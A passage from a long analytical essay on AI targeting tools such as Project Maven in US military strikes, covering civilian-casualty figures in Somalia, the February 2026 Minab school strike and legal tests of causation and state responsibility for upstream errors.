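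Part of the spread must come from differences in terrain, software version and what each test counted as correct. None of these figures measures the precision of a target list, and the software has changed since the tests. The comparison with analysts is still useful for thinking about review. If the software is wrong 40% of the time and the analyst 16% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object in only about 6% of cases (0.40 × 0.16). The analyst could look again whenever the two disagreed. But an analyst who accepts every label will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 16% without the software.

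Whether a human check makes the combination safer than the human or the AI alone depends on how independent the check is. Military practice could fall anywhere between 6% and 40%, and no published study has measured where it falls.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a field test comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. The first three rows below are Airwars' figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

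| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

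Neither increase can be attributed to Maven. Shortly before it was introduced, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without Maven.

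According to Kraus, the special operations troops who first received Maven in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and began using it only later, with a contractor's help. Some of the strikes in the right-hand column therefore probably had nothing to do with AI. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon has not said which strikes used it.

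Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. Maven may still have reduced harm, since looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Asked about the findings, Palantir called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians", but the Somalia figures do not support that claim either.

Official counts of civilian casualties are of little help here. The Intercept (2020) reported that, by February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia: a mother and her child killed near El Buur in April 2018. A Pentagon investigation of that strike, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. There is no public evidence that Maven was involved. People can follow approved procedures and still kill civilians without AI misleading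 them, so conventional review is an imperfect standard for judging AI.

### What reviewers could see at Barisha

The strike on the three men at Barisha shows that a human decision may add little when attention is elsewhere. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, 300 metres away, so when Maven picked out the vehicle, the people watching had no earlier observations to help them judge who was inside. The ground commander had the authority to refuse an attack, but had a raid to protect and presumably very little time.

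The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, from Manson's book. In a later case, the military could not say whether AI had been involved. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of Central Command said that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been used, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. If the military does not record which strikes began with an AI suggestion, it cannot measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

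### When software sees what people miss

The same ability that exposed the vehicle at Barisha could save lives. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid, one of Maven's algorithms detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software that can find a hidden person could also find a child who wanders into the frame a minute before a strike, when the human screeners are all looking at the target.

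*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examines how people make these mistakes, drawing on thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify problems that AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. A program might have caught that error by comparing the reported location with the pilot's aim point, without having to judge who was a fighter.

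A member of the Maven team went further, arguing that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed Maven, which had not assisted in that strike. He could be right if the crew failed to see someone whom an algorithm would have spotted. If they saw everything but misunderstood it, a better detector would not have corrected the mistake. Another team member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the 60% and 84% figures contradict this, at least for the version they describe.

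The best version of this case uses AI to look for civilians instead of targets. If such a program wrongly reports a family in an empty building, an officer who defers to it will hold fire, and the strike will be delayed or lost. Automation bias favours civilians in that situation, but it endangers them when the program misses a family that is there, because the officer sees no warning and may assume the building is empty.

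Even software that makes each strike safer can increase total deaths if it also makes targets easier to find and strikes easier to approve. For this reason, Kraus considers the net effect on civilians unclear. In Somalia, with 153 strikes instead of 64, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25.

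## What happened at the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It is the best-documented case of a targeting error that got past every reviewer. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and American target records still listed it as military. The case resembles that of the bakery, except that people disagree about how much software contributed to the error.

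### The strike and the death toll

The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, although most news reports call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026) has collected accounts of the morning from parents, teachers and pupils. After hearing of strikes on Tehran, the staff began phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. Sonar Salari's mother took the call at 11:08 and rang her husband, who reached the school at 11:20, just as a missile struck. He and nine-year-old Sonar died.

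After the first explosion, staff led some of the children to the prayer room, and a second missile hit that part of the building. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had started ringing parents while the principal still thought it unnecessary, and 14 of her 22 pupils had already left. She and the other eight died in the prayer room, while her classroom stayed mostly intact. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry spoke of three attacks. Just Security, an American law and security journal, also describes a third strike, which probably landed close by.

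Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars puts the total at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children, and has names for 157 of the dead. In March Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, reported at least 165 civilians killed, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a figure of at least 175 that Iranian authorities had given to The New York Times.

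*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) gives the highest death toll, 168 children and 14 adults, citing Iranian state media. The Guardian had earlier quoted state media as saying that 168 people were killed in total, so somebody may have mistaken that total for the number of children. The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts are the most reliable, because both are based on lists of individual victims and Airwars found independent sources for nearly all of the prosecutor's names.

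The physical evidence points to an American missile, contradicting President Trump's statement that Iran had probably hit the school. Munitions experts identified fragments found at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that American warships fire, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of another Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American missiles also hit at least six other buildings in the base, which suggests that planners attacked the school because they treated it as part of the base.

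### How a school stayed on the target list

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check when the school building stopped being part of the base. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting published by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes three such images. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows people playing in the yard.

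The school's brightly coloured walls were visible from above by 2018, and its playground markings were visible in the months before the strike. The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. Reuters found that it had a website with years of photographs of the children, and that a local business directory listed it.

The American record did not change. The military keeps its authoritative list of potential targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

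The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs both databases. According to The New York Times (2026), the agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. So an old entry for a small naval site could go unexamined for years, until a president made the Iranian navy a priority and planners needed to target its buildings at short notice.

One analyst did notice the change and recorded it, as a careful reviewer should. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst entered it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached the commanders. At least two of the military's intelligence databases have never had such a link. This is the same failure described earlier for an aid agency's register and a target list, except that here both records belonged to the same government.

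Others reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the database. In a letter that draws on the press reports, Senator Tim Kaine complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). If the reviewers consulted only the database, they were checking an old entry against itself, and each new review date would have made the entry look more trustworthy to the next reader. This is a guess, because no public document shows what the reviewers looked at.

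### The checks before the attack

The account of the final weeks comes mostly from anonymous sources. According to 袁's summary of what three of them told CNN, both the MIDB and MARS databases clearly marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

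The sources blame Pentagon leaders, who kept demanding targets. They say analysts at Central Command had time to update only the "high-level" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and could threaten American forces directly. The school was among the low-level targets, some of which were still based on ten-year-old information. Updating the high-level targets first made some sense because a launcher can move overnight, but a building can change hands, and an old entry would not show that.

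If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken 500 hours, or about a week for 13 people. The full list was certainly longer, and some buildings would have needed far more than half an hour. But the school was among the easy cases, because an analyst with a recent image and an internet connection could have found its playground or website in minutes. This doesn't settle whether the law required that check.

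American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the opening strikes of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A review without vetting could have confirmed that a naval base suited the commander's objectives but not whether the school building was part of the base.

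Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage explains part of the failure but doesn't excuse the commanders, who knew how few specialists they had when they decided how many targets to strike.

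People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's outdated data. No public account names the person who then approved the target or describes the file they had. A Tomahawk missile has no pilot who might have seen children in the yard and turned back.

### The dispute over AI's part

People began to suspect AI within days, partly because the press had just reported on Claude's use in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer cited five people who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but that officials thought human error more likely. It added that Claude did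 not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) reached the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor that relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In April, the law professor Rebecca Crootof made the argument about the Pentagon as an institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

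The dates support this view. The fence was up by 2016 and Project Maven began in 2017, so the record was wrong before Maven could have affected it. No public evidence shows that software first proposed the school as a target. The reports that followed in the summer, about the missed note and the bypassed warnings, also described failures of people and of an old database.

In September Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg article, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The cuts had affected an office that works to protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that staff had relied on Maven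 to flag old data instead of checks that used to take analysts hours.

The investigators reportedly listed reliance on Maven among several contributing causes, which is compatible with the earlier reports that people had made the decisive mistakes. Some headlines went further, including *Pentagon Blames AI* and, on the French site Developpez.com, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike. Калинин's (2026) headline in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* ("a failure of intelligence and technology"), was closer to the finding.

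Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. That is fair about the false entry, since the DIA maintained the database and the 2019 note was in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. But it is still reasonable to ask a company that sells software for combining other people's data whether its users could see how old the data were.

The July and September reports are hard to reconcile on this point. CNN's sources said the warnings existed and commanders bypassed them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, without naming the software. Maven's part in the error was small if the officers who approved the school as a target saw a warning and went ahead, but much larger if the warning stayed in MIDB and did not appear on Maven's map.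 In that case, the officers might have made an error of omission, taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the entry was current. Different officers could also have seen different screens. The Pentagon would have to publish or at least describe the file to settle this.

AI may also have contributed by speeding up the campaign, even if it never processed the school's record. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If software let the force plan that many strikes at once, it also increased the number of old entries that analysts had to update. A slower campaign might have left a low-priority naval building for the second week, and somebody might have looked at a new image by then. This is conjecture, and the demand for targets came from the Pentagon's leaders regardless.

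The same facts can also support using more software. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that a program could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Such a program might have found the school's directory listing.

### The official response

American officials had strong evidence early on that the United States was responsible. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours, according to the French summary of Bloomberg's report. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Cohen reports that these pointed to American responsibility. In March an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners to those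 who carried out the strike.

Officials conceded much less in public. Hegseth told a congressional committee on 30 April that the "unfortunate situation remains under investigation". Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the same committee on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, and referred to a "girl's school that is an active IRGC base". He would not say that the United States was responsible, and he denied that the preliminary inquiry had reached a finding, saying it had only brought the matter to his attention. His description of the site repeats the error in the target record, since the satellite images show the school outside the base for about ten years.

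By then the investigation had apparently produced a report. Cooper had assigned the investigation to an outside general, whom the Pentagon has not named, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command kept that version, and an American official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

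CNN's sources were more suspicious. They said that commanders had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence, and that skipping it after such a prominent strike was unprecedented. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. One source said both could have gone ahead, and linked the decision to the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. The sources have no document to prove this motive, but they also described a practical problem that does not depend on it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran and might have used the findings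 to avoid similar mistakes.

Pressure to publish the findings grew over the summer. AP (2026) noted on 2 July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released any findings. Members of Congress demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In a letter on 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to sign off on the report and why the school had stayed on the list for years after the first warning. He wanted answers by 14 August.

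When Fox News asked Trump in July whether he would release the findings, he said he would have to speak to the generals. He acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that pictures of the missile fragments could be "AI generated". "I don't think there can be a conclusive report," he said. The review was still unreleased when Bloomberg described it in September. When Airwars last updated its entry on the strike, on 8 October, it listed the American position as "under investigation" and recorded that the US had conceded no civilian deaths.

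## When is an upstream contribution a cause of the harm?

After Minab, investigators reportedly listed both AI and human error as contributing causes, though headlines treated them as rival explanations. Lawyers call conduct a factual cause if it helped bring about the harm, and a legal cause if the link is also close enough to justify holding someone responsible. In their survey *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) complain that courts constantly confuse the two by using the word "cause" for both.

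### Minab and the but-for test

Under the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan 2026, *International Law Studies*) describes this as the dominant test in international courts. In the bakery case, the program's label easily meets the test because nobody would have considered the building without it. The analyst's acceptance and the commander's approval also meet it, since a harm can have any number of but-for causes.

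At Minab at least four things went wrong in succession: the old entry stayed in the target database, the analyst's 2019 note never reached the database, later reviewers revalidated the site, and commanders used the entry despite a warning. If any one of these had gone right, the school would probably have come off the list. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause, and nobody responsible for one can excuse themselves by pointing to the other three.

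This reasoning assumes that each safeguard would have worked if someone had used it. That is doubtful for the alert about old data that Maven reportedly failed to give. If the commanders ignored the warnings in the databases, they might also have ignored one on Maven's map, in which case the missing alert made no difference.

Suppose instead that officers could have seen a warning only on the map, that the map showed none, and that they would have ignored one anyway. Fixing the map alone would not have saved the school, and neither would having more careful officers alone. Neither failure passes the but-for test, although together they made the safeguard fail.

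Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a harm by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. Wright and Puppe agree that the cause of such a failure is whatever first made it irrevocable. If the commanders had resolved to strike every listed building before anyone opened the map, the missing alert contributed nothing. If the alert was already missing and nobody could have restored it in time, the fault in the software or its data caused the failure. An investigator would therefore need to know both what was on the screen and when the commanders decided to strike.

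### Two systems nominate the same building

Now suppose that two independent systems flag the bakery, one from satellite images and the other from phone records. Under the force's rules, one flag is enough to send a building to the commander. The analyst relies on both flags and passes the bakery on. If either system had not flagged the bakery, the other's flag would still have been enough to send it to the commander. By the but-for test, neither system caused the deaths, and each supplier can use the other's mistake as a defence.

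In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré counted a condition as causally relevant if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient for the result. Wright refined this idea in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

The test is applied to one link of the chain at a time, using only things that actually happened. The image system's nomination, an analyst who accepts such nominations and the one-nomination rule were together enough to put the bakery before the commander. Without the nomination, the other two would not have been enough. The same is true if the phone system's nomination replaces the image system's. Both nominations are therefore causes, just as two fires that merge and burn down a house are both causes of its destruction.

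Small changes to the facts alter the result. If the force had required two nominations, each would have been a but-for cause and the NESS test would have been unnecessary. If both systems had relied on the same outdated report, that report would have been a but-for cause of everything that followed. If the analyst had accepted the image system's nomination on Monday, and the phone system's had arrived on Tuesday and gone unread, only the image system's would have been a cause. The phone system's supplier would have made an equally bad mistake but been lucky that it didn't contribute to the harm. Wright and Puppe describe a similar case, in which a victim drinks a lethal poison but is killed with an axe before it takes effect.

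For this reason, what the analyst read matters. Under Wright's standard, information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in favour of that decision. A nomination that was open in another window but unread does not meet this standard.

Data-fusion software can create a harder case. Suppose a program adds up points from different sources and nominates any building that reaches 60. Satellite images give the bakery 60 points and phone records add 30. The phone records were neither necessary nor sufficient. Wright would still call them a cause, because their 30 points and 30 of the points from the images make 60. Puppe disagrees, since the images met the threshold alone. More suppliers count as causes on Wright's view, though he accepts that courts usually excuse a contribution that is trivial beside another.

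Some courts already reason this way. Wright and Puppe cite a 1990 German case in which a company's managers jointly decided not to recall a leather spray that had made customers ill. Each manager could have argued that the others would have outvoted him, but the Federal Court of Justice did not accept this as a defence. A member of a target board that unanimously approves a bad nomination could expect the same ruling from that court.

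Buchan notes that international courts have hardly used the NESS test. He gives the example of several states that separately launch cyberattacks, each sufficient to disable the same military network. Under the but-for test, none of them is responsible, which is a good reason for the courts to reconsider the NESS test.

When the but-for test fails, many judges in common-law countries ask instead whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" or made a "material contribution". A judge could easily say this of both nominations. Wright and Puppe object that these phrases only label a conclusion the judge has reached in some other way. The objection is strong in cases such as a ranking tool that moved the bakery from 200th to 30th on a list, because the judge has no method for deciding whether that was "substantial". These phrases do, however, let a court disregard contributions too small to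 matter, which neither the but-for test nor the NESS test can do.

### When the error rate triples

Sometimes the evidence shows that AI caused deaths but not which ones. Suppose an armed force carries out 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrongful. It then adopts an AI targeting system and carries out another 1,000 strikes against similar targets, of which 60 are wrongful. The increase of 40 is two thirds of the new total. Nobody recorded which targets the system nominated, so each of the 60 bereaved families can say that the system was probably a cause but cannot prove it.

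Two thirds is the minimum, because the system may have prevented some of the mistakes that people used to make. If it prevented 10 of the original 20, it must have caused 50 new ones to bring the total to 60, so its share would be five sixths. If it prevented all 20, it caused all 60. These figures assume that nothing else changed, which was not true in Somalia when Maven arrived.

The NESS test has a definite answer for each of the 60 strikes, but the families lack the evidence to find it. Some American courts have accepted statistics when such evidence is missing. If a risk factor multiplies the rate of a harm by R, the excess makes up (R − 1)/R of the cases, which is more than half when R is greater than 2. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disorder among people vaccinated against swine flu. The court held that if the vaccine more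 than doubled the risk, the plaintiff had met the burden of proof, because the vaccine was then the more likely explanation in each case. Other American courts have rejected this approach.

Here R is 3, so all 60 families would win against the supplier, including any whose relatives would have died without the system. If the rate had risen only to 3.5%, R would be 1.75 and the excess would be 43% of the cases. None of the 35 families would then win, even though the system would have caused at least 15 of the strikes.

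Wright (2011) argues in *Proving Causation* that group statistics can justify a bet about what happened in a particular case, but not the belief a court needs, which requires evidence about the case itself. He cites a 1998 German decision on a doctor who had failed to diagnose an illness. The court held that a 70% statistical probability that prompt treatment would have prevented the patient's injury was not enough, so the families' two thirds would not be enough either.

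The evidence Wright wants might be a log showing that the bakery first appeared as a software nomination and that the analyst had no other source. Such logs would show which of the 60 strikes the software had a part in. But if courts insist on such evidence and the force keeps no logs, the supplier benefits. According to Wright and Puppe, when causation is generally impossible to prove, courts have either presumed it or made the defendant pay in proportion to its probability. With proportional payment, each family would receive two thirds of its loss, and the supplier would pay the equivalent of 40 full claims. If the system prevented no mistakes, that total is correct, but each family would receive either too little or too much.

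The state that carried out the strikes has much less to gain from the uncertainty. It is responsible for its analysts' mistakes, whether they made them unaided or by trusting the software. If all 60 strikes broke international law, the state owes reparation for all of them. The uncertainty protects those further upstream, such as the supplier and the official who chose the system.

### Does the approving officer break the chain?

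Tests of factual cause count far too many things as causes. The oxygen in a room is a factual cause of a fire there, and the builders of the Minab naval base are a factual cause of the strike on the school. Courts have to stop tracing responsibility back at some point, and an obvious point is the last person who could have said no.

Hart and Honoré tried to explain how ordinary people choose one cause of an event from many. Andrew Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, summarises their answer as two principles. People pick out whatever departs from the normal course of events, so they blame a fire on a short circuit and not on oxygen. They also give special weight to human choices, such as dropping a lighted cigarette. A "free deliberate and informed act" by someone who means to exploit a situation breaks the causal link between the harm and whoever created the situation,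 even if the act was predictable.

The commander who approved the strike on the bakery acted freely and deliberately but was not informed, because the commander thought the building was an arms store. The approval therefore does not break the causal chain. It would if the commander had known about the family upstairs and used the label as a pretext. This limits what an armed force gains by saying that a human made the decision, because the software's error remains part of the explanation when it misled that human.

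The Minab commanders fall between these examples. According to CNN's sources, they had warnings that the information was out of date, but nobody has reported that they knew the building was a school. Taking a risk with old data is not an informed choice to bomb children, so Hart and Honoré's principle of choice does not settle the matter, and the answer has to depend on abnormality instead.

What counts as normal depends on habit and setting. Hart and Honoré point out that oxygen could well be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes care to exclude it. If analysts in an office usually spend half an hour on each target, one who approves a building in 20 seconds has done something abnormal and may well be the cause of the resulting harm. If everyone there takes 20 seconds, the haste is part of the background, and we look again to the bad label and whoever set the pace. The hasty analyst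 may still be at fault, but that does not relieve the people upstream of responsibility.

Foreseeability leads to the same result. Wright and Puppe say that a later event relieves an earlier wrongdoer only if it was highly unexpected. A company that designs a screen for approving a thousand targets an hour should expect users to approve them without checking. Wright and Puppe add that the harm must result from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. If the company's fault was hiding the age of its data, the harm meets this test when a rushed officer relies on an old entry.

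Civil courts have traced such chains through several people. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York case about a shop that sold a rifle to a minor. The boy, his mother and a friend all played some part before a shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye, and the shop still had to pay $23,000. The court said it would stop following a defendant's "active force" once that force had come to rest "in a position of apparent safety". Lying unused for years did not necessarily put the Minab entry in such a position, because a target record exists so that someone can use it later, and it becomes less safe as the world around it changes.

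Wright thinks that none of this is about causation. He holds that the label "arms store" remains a cause of the deaths even if the commander knew the truth, and that the only issue is whether its supplier should be liable. He and other critics say that judges appeal to common sense to hide policy decisions. Summers replies that psychology experiments support both of Hart and Honoré's principles, so judges may be reasoning as ordinary people do. Even if he is right, the evidence helps less with targeting software than with fires and cigarettes, because few people have any sense of what is normal in a targeting office. A judge would do better to state openly why a supplier should or should not be liable for what hasty users do.

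The approaches give different results when a customer's misuse is deliberate and predictable. If a company keeps selling software to a force that it knows bombs bakeries on purpose, Hart and Honoré's principle of choice makes the force's commanders the cause, while a foreseeability test still counts the company as a cause. Criminal law avoids this dispute because it can treat the company's managers as accomplices, who can be liable without having caused the crime themselves.

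### What a state should have foreseen

Buchan applies these ideas to Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits states from using force against one another. Most commentators think a state breaks this rule only if it intends to use force, and usually only if it intends to use it against the state it hits. On that view, a state whose drone misidentifies its target and strikes a neighbouring country has not used force unlawfully against that country. Buchan argues that the state is responsible if it caused the harm, regardless of intention or negligence.

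Buchan's main historical evidence closely resembles Minab. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the Central Intelligence Agency had reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing the error. China called the attack a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Other scholars draw the opposite lesson, because China never specifically accused the United States of breaking the ban on the use of force. Buchan concedes this, so the episode is weak support for either side. Recent government statements on cyberattacks are better evidence for his view, and none of them requires intention or negligence. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

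When responsibility does not require fault, causation has to limit its scope. Buchan combines the but-for test with a test of reasonable expectation, namely whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm in the ordinary course of events. He prefers this to a directness test, which excludes indirect effects, and to a proximity test, which he finds vague. The reasonable expectation test is also stricter than negligence, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for a harm it should have expected.

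For AI, this means that a state that deploys a system without adequate testing is responsible for almost anything the system does. Interference by an outsider breaks the chain of causation only if the state could not reasonably have foreseen it. The state remains responsible if a hacker corrupts the training data of a poorly protected system, but not if the system was secure and the attack unprecedented. An officer's approval does not break the chain, because the officer acts for the state.

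Some critics say that foreseeability leads to unlimited liability, since people can foresee almost anything. Buchan replies that the standard is what a reasonable state would have expected. That answer works for freak weather but less well for error rates. A force whose tests show that one nomination in ten is wrong should expect about 100 errors in 1,000 nominations, but it cannot tell which they will be. If expecting errors in general is enough, the state is responsible for every wrongful strike that follows. If the state must have foreseen the error about a particular building, it is responsible for hardly any, and even careful testing does not change that. The general reading fits Buchan's purpose better, because he wants to prevent a gap in accountability. Under that reading, testing a system also makes its ordinary errors more foreseeable.

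His argument has little direct bearing on Minab. The United States was already using force against Iran deliberately, so whether it broke the ban does not depend on a mistake about one building. The argument would matter much more if an upstream error had sent the missile into a neighbouring country.

### How close a link each area of law demands

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the standard articles on state responsibility, says that the required causal link can differ between obligations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) repeated the point in 2022. The differences are large enough that the same upstream failure can count as a cause under one rule but not another.

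A commander can breach the duty to take precautions in attack without causing a death. Skipping a feasible check breaches the duty even if the building turns out to be full of rockets. If a proper check was feasible, the Minab commanders could not defend skipping it by proving that it would also have missed the school.

Whether command responsibility requires a causal link depends on the court. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires that the crimes occurred "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, an ICC pre-trial chamber held in 2009 that it was enough if the failure increased the risk of the crimes. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018, mainly on another ground, and its judges disagreed about causation. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required no causal link,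 partly because a superior can be liable for failing to punish a crime that is already over. A commander who tolerated a system that tripled the rate of wrongful strikes would meet the 2009 standard for causation, even if nobody could trace any particular strike to the system. For the commander to be liable, the strikes would also have to be crimes, which honest mistakes usually are not.

Complicity requires a real contribution but not a necessary one. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime, and held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the crime would have failed without it. The International Law Commission likewise says that one state's aid to another need not be essential if it contributed significantly. If the bakery were the target of a deliberate crime, a supplier who knowingly helped could not escape liability by showing that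 a second system had nominated the same building. Wright and Puppe's objection that "substantial" is vague still applies, since judges have no scale for measuring the effect of one item on a long list.

Reparation by a state usually requires the closest causal link. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Bosnia could establish the breach without proving that Serbian action would have succeeded, but to obtain compensation it had to show, in the judgment's words, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the deaths. The court awarded no money because it could not be sure that Serbia would have prevented the genocide if it had tried. A state that failed to check a target could use the same argument if it could show that the check would probably have found nothing. That would be difficult at Minab, because the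 playground was visible from above.

The ICJ was more flexible in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed for its part in the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It accepted that when several actors contribute to an injury, one of them may sometimes have to repair all of it, while in other cases the court should divide the responsibility. A court could therefore award reparation where two causes were each sufficient, even without the NESS test. For Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, the court reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that its failures had not caused a particular injury.

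The court also did not trace each death. It estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, and awarded a single sum of $225 million for these and other injuries to people. A court that took this approach to the 60 wrongful strikes could award compensation for all of them without knowing which ones began with the software.

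## What care does the law of war require before an attack?

The law of war's main list of precautions before an attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, nevertheless considers all three bound by its rules on precautions. In *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for Just Security, Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, also treats Article 57 as customary law. The ICRC's study of customary law restates Article 57's duties as Rules 15 to 21.

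### The duties in Article 57

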